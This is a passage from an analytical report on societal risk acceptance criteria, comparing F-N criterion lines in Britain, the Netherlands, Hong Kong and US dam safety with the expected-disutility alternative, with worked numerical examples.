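| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 500,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

The transport committee had drawn its own "negligible" line a thousand times below its limit of 0.1 / n, which is also 0.0001 / n. The lower boundary therefore stayed where it was while the upper one came down. (The formula could be extended to a million deaths, where it would allow one accident in 100 million years, but HSE wrote the criterion for chemical sites and the like.)

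In HSE's scheme, the upper limit expresses a right to protection that no benefit can normally outweigh, whereas the ALARP rule below it weighs costs against benefits. Suppose that the only major accident possible at a site would kill 50 people and that its frequency is exactly at the limit, so that the site causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. At the guidance's figure of £1.65 million per prevented death, eliminating the risk is worth £16,500 a year. Multiplying this by ten, the highest factor the guidance mentions, would require the operator to spend up to £165,000 a year. If the accident were slightly more frequent, the site would be in the intolerable region, where operators are supposed to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

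In practice the line was less binding than this. HSE told its inspectors that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, and the guidance relabels the region above the line as "uncomfortably high". Operators were expected to make cheap improvements voluntarily and could postpone larger ones until they replaced old equipment. The limits on individual risk, one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, rarely affected decisions either, because most British industries were already well below them.

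Planning decisions about new buildings near chemical sites did not use the line. HSE advised against most housing where the individual risk was above ten in a million a year and did not object where it was below one in a million. A supermarket does not fit this scheme, because each shopper is there only briefly but the shop is always full. HSE therefore treated 100 shoppers as equivalent to ten houses. In a 2007 announcement carried by Wired-Gov, it proposed that planning authorities also consider estimates of societal risk.

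HSE called its limits guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and warned that the limit for multiple deaths might not be valid for burst dams or crushes in stadiums. It acknowledged that F-N curves have drawbacks but said it had found them helpful "in the absence of much else".

### Judging a curve by its worst point

Evans and Verlander had published their objection to such lines four years earlier. They argued that judging risks against a criterion line can lead to conclusions that are unreasonable or that contradict one another. Both faults come from the way a curve is tested against a line.

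To apply the test, one divides the frequency on the curve by the frequency the line allows, at every number of deaths, and keeps the largest ratio:

v = max F(n) / C(n).

The activity passes if v, which Evans and Høj call the intolerability measure, is no more than 1. v is the factor by which one would have to raise or lower the line to make it just touch the curve. Only the curve's worst point affects the result. In decision theory, a minimax rule picks the option whose worst score is smallest.

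A limit line can reject an activity that causes fewer deaths on average than one it accepts, as an invented example shows. The example uses the line C(n) = 1 / n, which keeps the numbers simple but is a hundred times more lenient than the British one. A chemical plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.012 times a year. The line allows 0.01, so the plant scores 1.2 and fails, with an average of 1.2 deaths a year. A railway has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows the line exactly, so it scores 1 and passes. Its average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 deaths a year.

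The railway is more dangerous than the plant by almost any standard. It has accidents with 100 or more deaths nearly as often, its worst accidents kill ten times as many people, and it also has many smaller ones. The plant's curve is higher only between 84 and 100 deaths. A regulator who followed the limit line would still make the plant's owner act first.

Høj makes the same comparison with the British line, 0.01 / n. A system whose accidents all kill the same number of people, and which just meets this line, causes 0.01 deaths a year. A system whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths causes 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as many, although both systems are "just acceptable".

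### Two verdicts that do not add up

The charge of inconsistency concerns what happens when an analyst treats two systems as one. Evans and Verlander require the combined system to be tolerable if both systems are tolerable, intolerable if both are intolerable, and exactly at its limit if both are exactly at theirs. Its limit is the sum of the two separate limits, since it does the work of both systems.

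Their counterexample again uses C(n) = 1 / n. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year with ten deaths each, and system 2 has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each.

| System | Accidents a year with 10 or more deaths | Accidents a year with 100 or more deaths | Limit | Score v | Average deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 / n | 1 | 1 |
| System 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 / n | 1 | 1 |
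| Both, doubled limit | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2 / n | 0.55 | 2 |
| Both, undoubled limit | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1 / n | 1.1 | 2 |

Each system is exactly at its limit, so the combined system should score 1 against the doubled limit. At ten deaths, however, it has 0.11 accidents a year where 0.2 are allowed, a ratio of 0.55, and at 100 deaths the ratio is 0.5. The score falls by almost half although neither system has become safer. This happens because the two systems reach their limits at different sizes of accident. System 1 never kills 100 people, so it doesn't use its allowance for such accidents, and when the systems are combined, that allowance counts towards system 2's accidents.

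The effect can also turn two failures into a pass. If both systems had accidents 50% more often, each would score 1.5 and fail, but together they would score 0.825 against the doubled limit and pass. An owner with two intolerable sites could therefore satisfy the regulator by reporting them as one.

If the limit is not doubled, the combined system scores 1.1 and fails. This result can be consistent, because two risks that are each tolerable alone may well be too much for the same community, as the people of Canvey had argued. But it is odd that the score rises by only 10% when the average number of deaths doubles. The owner also has a reason to split the site into two companies, each with a full limit of its own.

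The result therefore depends on what counts as one system. HSE treated everything that one company controls at one location as a single activity, and did the same for a whole pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A regulator dividing a limit among AI developers would face the same choice.

A company that sets one risk limit for all its facilities has to divide it among them. In *Risk Criteria*, a paper from Risktec, Steve Lewis (2007) imagines a company that could survive an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 300 years across all its facilities. If it has 30 facilities and gives them equal shares, the limit for each is one such accident in 9,000 years. The company could instead give larger facilities larger shares, since they produce more, but Lewis warns that managers may misuse this to keep a facility within its limit.

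### Adding up the harm instead

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule from statistical decision theory, which is to minimise expected disutility. A disutility function, u(n), states how bad an accident with n deaths is. One multiplies it by the frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths, f(n), and adds up the results:

expected disutility = f(1) u(1) + f(2) u(2) + f(3) u(3) + …

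If each death counts equally, u(n) = n and the sum is the average number of deaths a year. By this measure, the plant scores 1.2 and the railway 7.5. Systems 1 and 2 score 1 each and 2 together, so if the limit is 1 for each and 2 for the pair, each system and the pair are exactly at their limits. The contradiction can't arise, because a given accident adds the same amount to the total whichever system it belongs to.

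The rule can include catastrophe aversion by using a function that rises faster, such as u(n) = n². An accident with 100 deaths then counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each. System 1 scores 10, system 2 scores 100, and the two together score 110, so the rule is still consistent. The plant scores 120 and the railway about 1,990. Catastrophe aversion therefore can't justify a line that fails the plant and passes the railway, since it makes the railway look even worse.

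Høj points out that the slope of a criterion line corresponds to the exponent in such a function. The British slope of minus 1 corresponds to u(n) = n, and a slope of minus 2 to u(n) = n². If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 100 deaths counts as 70 billion francs under the second function, while 100 separate deaths would come to 700 million. Anyone who draws a steep line accepts weights like these, possibly without having calculated them. Høj would rather estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents and include them as costs.

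HSE itself moved some way towards the alternative. Its guidance for inspectors notes that research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents, and recommends using the average number of deaths to guide judgements. It gives the upper boundary as 75,000 and the lower one as 520, without a unit. Both make sense as deaths per million years, because a curve that follows 0.01 / n up to 1,000 deaths gives an average of about 75,000, and one that follows 0.0001 / n up to 100 deaths gives about 520.

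The new test was much more lenient towards sites with one large accident, because HSE had derived its upper boundary from the most dangerous curve that could pass the line. A site where an accident would kill 100 people once in 5,000 years exceeds the line by a factor of two, but its average of 0.02 deaths a year is only about a quarter of the upper boundary of 0.075.

### What defenders of the line can answer

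One reply is that a line only sorts cases for closer study. Lewis describes companies that may use it as a reporting line, referring any facility above it to senior management, who decide whether to proceed. A wrong "fail" in such a system only leads to some extra analysis. A wrong "pass" is more serious because nobody looks at the case again, and the railway in the example would wrongly pass. An analyst can prevent this by also calculating the average, which takes little time once the curve exists.

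A line is also easier to agree on than a disutility function. HSE observed that there were no generally accepted weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause. At Canvey, ministers could declare a particular risk just tolerable without stating any such weights. This helps a regulator who needs a decision that the public will regard as legitimate, but the slope of the line still contains the weights. The Canvey decision also concerned existing plants that would have been expensive to close, so it is weak evidence of what people would accept from a new plant.

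Defenders of the limit line can also say that an average hides what a curve shows, as it did for the quarry, the dam and the laboratory. Lewis adds that a limit on average deaths tends to favour whichever design needs the fewest workers, and that he knows of no organisation with such a limit. The information hidden by an average is a reason to draw the curve, but Evans and Verlander object to using a limit line to make the decision. A regulator can look at the whole curve and still compare options by expected disutility.

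Expected disutility also has a practical weakness, because it needs a frequency for every size of accident, including the largest and least known. With u(n) = n², about half of the railway's score comes from accidents with exactly 1,000 deaths, which happen once in 1,000 years. If they really happened once in 10,000 years, the score would fall by 45%. A line test also depends on such guesses, but it at least shows at which number of deaths an activity passes or fails.

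### The argument in 2023

The dispute was still open in June 2023, when structural engineers met in Trondheim, Norway, to discuss how much risk to life is acceptable. *Workshop on Risk Acceptance Criteria in Civil Engineering Decision Making*, the announcement by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) and its partner, criticizes "incoherent regulations, standards, and codes" and the lack of a commonly accepted rationale. At the workshop, Evans and Høj restated the 1997 argument, and Høj concluded that F-N criterion lines cannot be recommended for evaluating risk. But engineers still learn the method from textbooks such as TU Delft's, which also allows for a cut-off in frequency or deaths.

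Köhler and Høj, in *Introduction to Risk Acceptance Criteria*, raised a different difficulty at the workshop, which affects any fixed limit, including one on the average. A risk estimate depends on what the analyst knows, so two competent analysts can calculate different risks for the same bridge, and one may pass it while the other fails it. (Notes from the group work at the JCSS workshop recommend calling the procedure "knowledge-based" and not insisting on its subjectivity.)

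They prefer to compare safety measures with one another. Under what they call the marginal life-saving principle, an owner has to keep adding measures as long as each one costs less per expected life saved than society is willing to pay. If a barrier costs 2 million francs and prevents an average of 0.5 deaths over its lifetime, it costs 4 million francs per life saved, so the owner has to build it if society is willing to pay 7 million. An error that affects the estimates with and without the barrier equally, such as a missing scenario that the barrier would not prevent, does not change whether the owner has to build it.

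A rule of this kind would approve any risk that nobody can reduce at a reasonable cost, however large. Köhler and Høj therefore say that absolute upper limits become relevant when only very inefficient safety measures are available. They regard such a limit as a "reality check" on whether the activity is feasible.

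## The Netherlands: a steeper line and the dispute over extra weight for large accidents

Britain's limit line gives large accidents no extra weight. The Dutch line for hazardous sites does. Dutch regulators call societal risk "group risk", and Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, gives their criterion for a single site as

C(n) = 0.001 / n².

This line has a slope of minus 2, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

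| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line | British upper limit | British "broadly acceptable" boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 10,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 billion years | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

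At ten deaths, the Dutch line meets the level below which British inspectors saw no need to reduce risk further. At 1,000 deaths, it is 100 times lower than that level and 10,000 times lower than the British upper limit.

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the Netherlands with the United Kingdom and was surprised to find that land use around chemical plants and levels of risk had ended up very similar, despite the steeper Dutch line. He warns that criteria can mean different things in different legal systems even when the numbers are the same. A line's practical effect depends on what happens to a site that crosses it, and in the Netherlands that has changed several times.

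### A line drawn for filling stations

The Dutch line began with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). Ale (2023), in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*, describes how oil exporters used to burn off propane and butane at the well, but after the 1973 oil crisis charged customers for the whole barrel. The oil companies needed a use for the gas, and low taxes made it attractive as a car fuel, so applications to open LPG filling stations rose sharply. In 1978, a tank truck exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed 216 people. That December, another exploded during a delivery to a filling station in the Dutch town of Wijchen, but the driver reacted quickly and nobody was hurt.

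The government's first rule, also from 1978, allowed no houses within 25 metres of an LPG tank, two between 25 and 50 metres, eight between 50 and 100, and fifteen between 100 and 150. This was already a crude limit on group risk, because it capped the number of households that one explosion could reach.

The government also asked TNO, a Dutch research institute, to study the whole LPG supply chain. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, TNO calculated the average number of deaths, the probability of death for a person at a given place, and the probability that an accident would kill a given number of people. The Netherlands later based its criteria for individual risk and group risk on the second and third measures, not on the average, which Evans and Verlander would have used.

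A committee preparing the national LPG policy needed a limit on acceptable risk, because choosing between the options on safety alone would often mean not selling LPG at all. The committee's chairman asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop somewhere. It can stop only if some remaining risk is acceptable, so the committee proposed numbers to define that risk, and ministers presented them to parliament in February 1984. About 800 filling stations had to be adapted, moved or closed, but there was only enough money for 204. The government drew up an inventory of the remaining problems only after a fireworks explosion killed 23 people in Enschede in 2000.

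*Premises for Risk Management*, a policy document of the late 1980s, extended the approach to other hazards. Ale writes that its drafters wanted to express the observation that the public judges major accidents much more by their size than by their probability.

The line for filling stations later became the line for every site covered by the Seveso Directive, the European law on major chemical hazards. A filling station and a large chemical works therefore had the same risk allowance. Jongejan argues that equal allowances make sense only if the sites are broadly alike. He would divide a national allowance by what it costs each site to reduce its risk or, if that is too hard to estimate, by how much dangerous material each site handles.

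The line for transporting dangerous goods is 0.01 / n² for each kilometre of a route. In one of Jongejan's examples, every kilometre of a 25-kilometre route is exactly at the limit. On a second route of the same length, one kilometre is at five times the limit and the others have very little risk. An inspector who tests one kilometre at a time will pass the first route and object to the second, although its total risk is only about a fifth of the first route's.

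### From a limit to a reference point, and then to a map

*Premises for Risk Management* called its numbers limits, but the government postponed binding rules. Outside the chemical industry, hardly anyone knew how large the risks were, so nobody could predict what the limits would do to town planning. The External Safety Decree of 2004 made the criterion for individual risk legally binding. Authorities then had to refuse any permit that would put houses, schools or hospitals where the yearly risk of death was above one in a million.

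The group-risk line had a weaker status. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by a network of Dutch safety experts, calls it an orientation value, not a hard legal norm, and says municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with it. They had to justify their decision if a site was above the line and, according to TU Delft, also if it was below. This weakens Evans and Verlander's objection, because somebody still has to defend the risk when a site wrongly passes.

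The Environment Act, in force since 2024, keeps the test for individual risk but replaces the group-risk assessment with "attention areas". These are the zones around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people indoors, with separate zones for fire, explosions and toxic clouds. In the version that Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving described in 2020, each zone extends as far as any accident more frequent than once in a billion years could be lethal, although officials were still discussing whether to use once in 100 million years instead. Municipalities can require new buildings in the fire and explosion zones to withstand heat or blast.

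The briefing gives two reasons for the change. An evaluation had found that the F-N curve meant little to local politicians and residents. Planners had also used the curve to test finished plans, when it was too late for a serious discussion of safety measures. A map of attention areas is available before planners start designing.

The map leaves out most of what the curve contained. If two plants could have the same explosion, one once in 1,000 years and the other once in 10 million years, their attention areas are identical because both frequencies are above the cut-off. A plant surrounded by fields also has the same attention area as one surrounded by flats. The test for individual risk distinguishes the first pair, but it does not measure how many people live just beyond its boundary. Perhaps for this reason, the curve is still used informally. Den Breejen (2025), in *Groepsrisico beschouwen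 voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, reports that authorities often still consider the level of group risk when they decide on measures for new buildings, and questions whether this is useful.

### The mean plus three standard deviations

In the 1990s the Dutch engineer Han Vrijling and his colleagues proposed a way to judge the risk of an activity for the whole country. They added a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number of deaths varies, to the mean:

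E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β.

E(N) is the average number of deaths a year, σ(N) is its standard deviation and k is 3. The "policy factor" β makes the limit higher for voluntary activities with a direct benefit. In TU Delft's table, β is 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory.

The quarry and the dam from the start of this report each cause an average of one death a year. If the quarry kills exactly one worker every year, its standard deviation is zero and its score is 1. The dam has a 1% chance each year of killing 100 people, so its standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 9.95 and its score is 1 + 3 × 9.95, or about 31. With a limit of 10, the quarry would pass and the dam would fail.

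For rare accidents, this rule leads directly to a slope of minus 2. If a site has a small yearly probability p of an accident with N deaths, its standard deviation is about N√p, which is much larger than its mean. If there are M such sites and they fail independently, the standard deviation for the country is √M times as large. Ignoring the mean, the rule becomes 3 × √M × N√p ≤ 100β, which gives

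p ≤ (100β / 3)² / (M × N²).

The permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, N. With 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, the formula gives exactly the Dutch line, 0.001 / N². This agreement is weaker evidence for the line than it looks, because β is a choice. If β were 0.01, the table's value for factories and LPG stations, the line would be nine times stricter.

The table is also open to question because it rests on the idea that accident statistics reveal which risks society has found acceptable after long trial and error. Jongejan points out that this treats what is as what ought to be. He gives the example of a poor man who puts up with the high risk of driving to work in an old, unsafe car only because he has no alternative.

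The rule also has a mathematical flaw, because it can give a worse score to an activity that has become safer. Suppose the quarry's owner makes the work safer, so that each year there is an even chance of one death or none. The mean falls from 1 to 0.5, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.5, so the score doubles from 1 to 2 even though no year is worse than before. This cannot happen with a rare accident of fixed size, because reducing its probability lowers both the mean and the standard deviation. But anyone who also applies the rule to frequent accidents should check for this problem.

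### Harm beyond the death toll

In 1807 a barge carrying 17 tons of gunpowder stopped in the middle of Leiden so the captain could buy food. While he was away, his shipmate lit a cooking fire on deck. The explosion killed 151 people, injured more than 2,000 and made hundreds of houses uninhabitable. If the same number of people had died in separate accidents over a decade, the town would have kept its houses and its doctors would have coped with the injured.

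Supporters of a steeper line have this additional harm in mind. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving writes that one can regard group risk as a measure of social disruption. Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defends a slope of minus 2 partly because large accidents place an extra burden on the community. It also argues that this slope matches observed accidents and the results of risk analyses, and that plants with good safety measures can meet the criterion. These last two arguments show that the line is workable, but not that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 in separate accidents.

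A large accident can also damage institutions and public trust. After the Leiden explosion, the king of Holland asked his brother Napoleon for help, and an imperial decree of 1810 made businesses apply for a licence and kept the most dangerous ones away from houses. A count of deaths leaves out the burden on a government that has to rebuild confidence in this way. However, the new rules may also have saved lives, and a long series of small accidents might not have led to them.

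A village that loses most of its inhabitants may never recover, whereas a large city would survive the same number of deaths. This is a good reason to give extra weight to accidents that kill a large share of a community. But an F-N diagram shows the number of deaths, not the share, so 500 deaths count the same in a village of 600 people as in a city of a million.

It is also unclear why the extra harm should grow with the square of the death toll, as a slope of minus 2 implies. Jongejan notes that the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch dikes give every death the same value, however many people drown at once. Yet a flood can destroy a whole region, and the one in 1953 killed 1,835 people. If disruption justifies extra weight for a chemical accident, it is hard to see why it would not for a flood. One could defend the difference by saying that the flood analyses include economic losses separately,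 but analysts could do the same for chemical plants.

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) argues on different grounds against judging risks by averages alone. He says it matters who takes, runs or imposes a risk, and who has agreed to it. In one of his examples, a polluting factory benefits a country while its neighbours bear the entire health risk and receive only a small part of the gain. An analyst who adds up benefits and harms may find the factory worthwhile. Hansson would start from each neighbour's right not to be exposed to danger by others, and would normally allow exceptions only when the exposure is in that neighbour's own interest.

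This is a strong case against relying on the average, but it does not support a steeper line. Two plants can have the same F-N curve even if the neighbours of one voted for it and share its profits, while the neighbours of the other had no say. Whatever the slope of the line, either both plants meet the limit or both exceed it.

Another of Hansson's points gives more support to a strict limit. For people who are not experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that the risks calculated by different Dutch teams have varied by orders of magnitude. Analysts can rarely use records to correct their estimates for the largest accidents, so a regulator might want a wider safety margin for those accidents. But a steep line is a clumsy way to provide one, because it magnifies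 the effect of errors in the estimated death toll. If an analyst puts the toll at half its true value, a line with a slope of minus 1 allows the accident twice as often as it should, and a line with a slope of minus 2 allows it four times as often.

### What an accident signals

In 1984 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff objected to the assumption behind all such weights. They argued that an accident's impact on society depends more on what people infer from it about future danger than on how many people it kills. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology may convince people that they have underestimated the technology's danger, while a bus crash with an ordinary cause may kill dozens without changing anyone's view of buses.

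Dutch history fits this well. The explosion in Wijchen killed nobody, but it added to the doubts about LPG that led to TNO's study. Ale also recalls that the ministry dissolved its department for risks to the public in the early 1980s because it considered the problem solved. In late 1984 an LPG disaster in Mexico City killed 544 people and a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000. The ministry then reversed its decision. Neither accident had harmed the Dutch population, but the ministry's opinion of the danger at home had changed.

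If this view is correct, choosing a different slope will not fix the problem, because the weight should not depend on n at all. An accident, large or small, may still deserve extra weight when it reveals something new. To include this effect, an analyst has to estimate how surprising an accident would be and how people would respond, and an F-N diagram has no axis for either.

### Equal risks make large accidents more likely

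Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, showed in 1980 that catastrophe aversion conflicts with another common moral view, that society should spread risks equally. Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben face a danger that will kill one person on average, and the authorities can choose how to divide the risk between them.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
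| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann bears all the risk | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A separate coin toss for each | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides who dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Someone who wants equal risks will prefer the separate coin tosses to sacrificing Ann. But the tosses carry a 25% chance that both people will die, which is the "catastrophe" in this example. Someone who is averse to catastrophes and considers only the number of deaths must therefore prefer to sacrifice Ann.

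The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let Ann's risk be p and Ben's q, and let the two risks be independent. Both die with probability pq, and exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq. With the disutility function u(n) from the British debate, the expected disutility is

(p + q) u(1) + pq [u(2) − 2u(1)].

For a fixed total p + q, the product pq is largest when the risks are equal. Making the risks equal therefore improves the result only if the term in brackets is negative, which means that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, whereas catastrophe aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad.

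The single coin toss in the last row seems to avoid the problem, since it gives Ann and Ben equal risks and never kills both. However, a rule based only on the number of deaths rates this arrangement the same as sacrificing Ann, because exactly one person dies in each. A defender of catastrophe aversion can therefore answer Keeney by also counting fairness between individuals, but must then accept that death tolls and their probabilities are not enough to compare arrangements. Anything like the single toss is seldom possible at a chemical plant, because one explosion threatens all the neighbours at once.

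A hypothetical planning decision shows how the conflict can arise under the Dutch criteria. A company can build a simple depot beside a hamlet of ten people or a better-protected one beside a town of 1,000, and an explosion at either site would kill everyone living there. The yearly probability of an explosion is one in a million at the hamlet and one in 100 million at the town. The average number of deaths per year is therefore the same, and neither depot exceeds the limit for individual risk. But the probability at the hamlet is a tenth of the group-risk limit for ten deaths, while the probability at the town is ten times the limit for 1,000 deaths. The criteria therefore favour building at the hamlet, where each resident would bear 100 times the risk of a resident in the town.

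### Whether people want the extra weight

TU Delft attributes the slope of minus 2 to public aversion to large numbers of deaths. There is some evidence for this aversion. Jongejan cites psychological studies in which the potential for catastrophe helped explain how people perceive risks, and notes that a single large accident can shock a nation while many small ones pass almost unnoticed. But people's perception of a risk also depends on whether they can control the danger, whether they chose it, and how much they fear the kind of harm involved.

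These studies do not measure what people would give up to avoid a large accident. With a weight of n², one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. Someone who accepts this weight should be willing to let almost 1,000 people die in ten-death accidents to prevent one accident that kills 100. People may refuse that exchange even if they find the large accident more frightening.

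Surveys can test for catastrophe aversion by asking people to choose between preventing one large accident and preventing many small ones with the same total number of deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), a review by Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, found more evidence against such aversion than for it. The survey choices are hypothetical, and people may respond differently after a real disaster. But if the finding holds, regulators cannot justify a steep line by appealing to public preferences about deaths. They would have to show that the other harms of a large accident, such as ruined towns and lost trust, grow fast enough with its size to justify the line.

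## Hong Kong and large dams: limits beyond a thousand deaths

A sloping criterion line, however steep, permits accidents of any size if they are rare enough. Even the Dutch line, extended to 10,000 deaths, allows one such accident in 100 billion years. Hong Kong's limit instead drops vertically at 1,000 deaths, so it permits no larger accident at any frequency. The line used by the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns hundreds of dams, levels off at 1,000 deaths, so the permitted frequency stops falling as the number of deaths rises.

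### A vertical line in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has little flat land and had 6,880 people per square kilometre in 2019, so homes and hazardous sites end up close together. According to *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020), the government set up a committee in 1986 to control building around sites such as gas stores with 25 tonnes or more of LPG and waterworks with 10 tonnes or more of chlorine. The government adopted interim risk guidelines in 1990 and the present ones in 1993.

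Hong Kong's limit is set apart by its cut-off at 1,000 deaths, where it falls straight down to one in a billion a year. The Hong Kong Planning Department says the cut-off is meant to avoid major disasters with more than 1,000 deaths. Hung and Lee, who work for the territory's environment department, add that it keeps hazardous sites away from crowded districts and new housing away from hazardous sites. *The Environment*, a Hong Kong text from about 1990, calls the interim guidelines a "risk aversion" approach because they allow larger accidents less often, but every line with a downward slope does that, including the British one, which gives large accidents no extra weight.

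An absolute ban on accidents with more than 1,000 deaths would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that their frequency is zero. Regional authorities in Belgium have such a ban, according to Sandia National Laboratories, which surveyed risk limits for the US railway regulator in 2020. Hong Kong avoids this problem because its cut-off ends at one in a billion, and Hung and Lee describe anything rarer as "effectively non-credible". The cut-off is therefore still a limit on frequency. It matches the Dutch line at 1,000 deaths. The limit stays the same at 10,000 deaths, where the Dutch line is 100 times stricter.

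Early reactor designers also treated the worst accidents as not credible without calculating their frequency. A court case ended this practice in Hong Kong. In 2002 the environment department approved an aviation fuel depot for the airport. The risk assessment mentioned that a tank might release all its fuel at once, which could overflow the surrounding wall and kill people at a nearby steel mill. The assessors considered this so unlikely that they did not calculate the risk. The mill's owner lost in two lower courts, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the depot's permit. Since then, analysts have had to assess every accident more frequent than once in a billion years. If there are several rarer ones, they must also check what these add up to.

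An operator can also comply without proving such a tiny frequency, by ensuring that no accident at the site could kill 1,000 people. The government moved an explosives depot from Stonecutters Island, close to the city, to caverns in a bay with no access by land. It also plans to have waterworks generate chlorine as they need it instead of storing it. Hung and Lee report that in 1987 about 83,000 people had an individual risk above one in 100,000 a year from hazardous sites, and that by 2000 nobody did. These numbers come from models, but an inspector can check the changes behind them, such as the distance from a depot to the nearest flats.

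The cut-off works less well when the estimated death toll is close to a thousand. If an analyst expects the worst accident at a site to kill 900 people, the site only has to meet the sloping line. If the estimate is 1,100, the frequency must be below one in a billion. Few estimates of a death toll are accurate enough to distinguish 900 from 1,100.

### A line that levels off for American dams

A dam's owner can rarely move the dam or the town below it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes in the western United States, and the guideline for their yearly probability of failure has three parts:

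- For failures that would kill up to 10 people, it is one in 10,000.
- Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, it falls with a slope of minus 1, following 0.001 / n.
- Beyond 1,000 deaths, it stays at one in a million.

The bureau justifies the first part by pointing out that an average American's yearly chance of dying from any cause is about 90 times higher. The second part holds dams that could kill many people to a higher standard. The third part is a floor of one in a million, below which the bureau expects little benefit from further spending on a dam. Without the floor, dams that are already this safe would compete for funds with dams up to 100 times more likely to fail.

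The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale*, which accompanied the 2011 edition, refers to "increasing justification" to reduce a risk or understand it better, so a dam above the line does not automatically break a rule. Engineers must make a written case for each decision, and they may argue for leaving a dam above the line alone or for repairing one below it.

The 2011 chart also had a "low probability high consequence box" in its lower right-hand corner, where the bureau specifically applied the ALARP principle. The 2022 edition removed the box because ALARP now applies everywhere on the chart, and more strongly towards the right. The principle came into dam safety from British industry through the Australian National Committee on Large Dams. FERC (2020), the US energy regulator's guidance, includes the Australian advice on applying it.

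The floor makes a large difference for a dam above a city. Suppose such a dam has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 100,000 people. The dam meets the guideline, but it causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year, 100 times what the sloping part of the line allows. Hong Kong would require a fuel store that could kill this many people to be 1,000 times safer. The bureau's argument is convincing unless the dam can be improved cheaply, in which case spending the money there may save more lives than spending it on a small dam that is more likely to fail.

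The death toll in such a case is also very uncertain. The bureau's usual method of estimating it draws on about 60 past cases, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city.

### Separate points instead of a curve

The bureau plots a separate point for each way a dam could fail, rather than a cumulative F-N curve. Each point shows the yearly probability of that failure and the best estimate of the deaths it would cause. Engineers describe the failure as a sequence of events and multiply their probabilities, as in a reactor's event tree. In one sequence, water seeps through cracked rock beneath the dam and carries soil away until the crest collapses.

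Another point represents the dam as a whole, showing its total probability of failure and the average number of deaths a year. A hypothetical dam shows why both kinds of point are useful.

| Way of failing | Yearly probability | Deaths | Guideline for that many deaths | Average deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erosion under the dam | 1 in 50,000 | 40 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.0008 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 200,000 | 160 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0008 |
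| Flood over the top | 1 in 1 million | 800 | 1 in 800,000 | 0.0008 |
| Whole dam | about 1 in 38,500 | | | 0.0024 |

Each way the dam could fail is 20% below the guideline. But the sloping part of the line corresponds to an average of 0.001 deaths a year, and the dam as a whole is at 2.4 times that limit. The dam's F-N curve would exceed the same sloping line by only 4%, at 40 deaths. The bureau's test of the whole dam is therefore close to the one Evans and Verlander recommend.

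Dividing 0.0024 by the total probability gives an average of about 92 deaths per failure, though none of the failures in the table would kill 92 people. The bureau does not use this average, because a dam would fail in one specific way, with its own death toll.

### How far apart the limits are

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the Sandia National Laboratories survey to show how much regulators disagree about large accidents. For 1,000 deaths, they report acceptable yearly likelihoods from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous goods in Britain, to one in a hundred billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. The British figure may be ten times too high, since Sandia's formula for that line, 0.0001 / n, gives one in ten million. The upper limits, above which a risk is unacceptable, are one in 10,000 a year in Britain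 and one in a billion in Switzerland, a difference of a factor of 100,000.

Part of the gap comes from what each limit covers. The Swiss limit for road tunnels applies to a 100-metre section, whereas the British one applies to a whole community beside a road, railway or port. If all 100 sections of a ten-kilometre tunnel were at the Swiss limit, the total would be one in ten million a year, still only a thousandth of the British limit.

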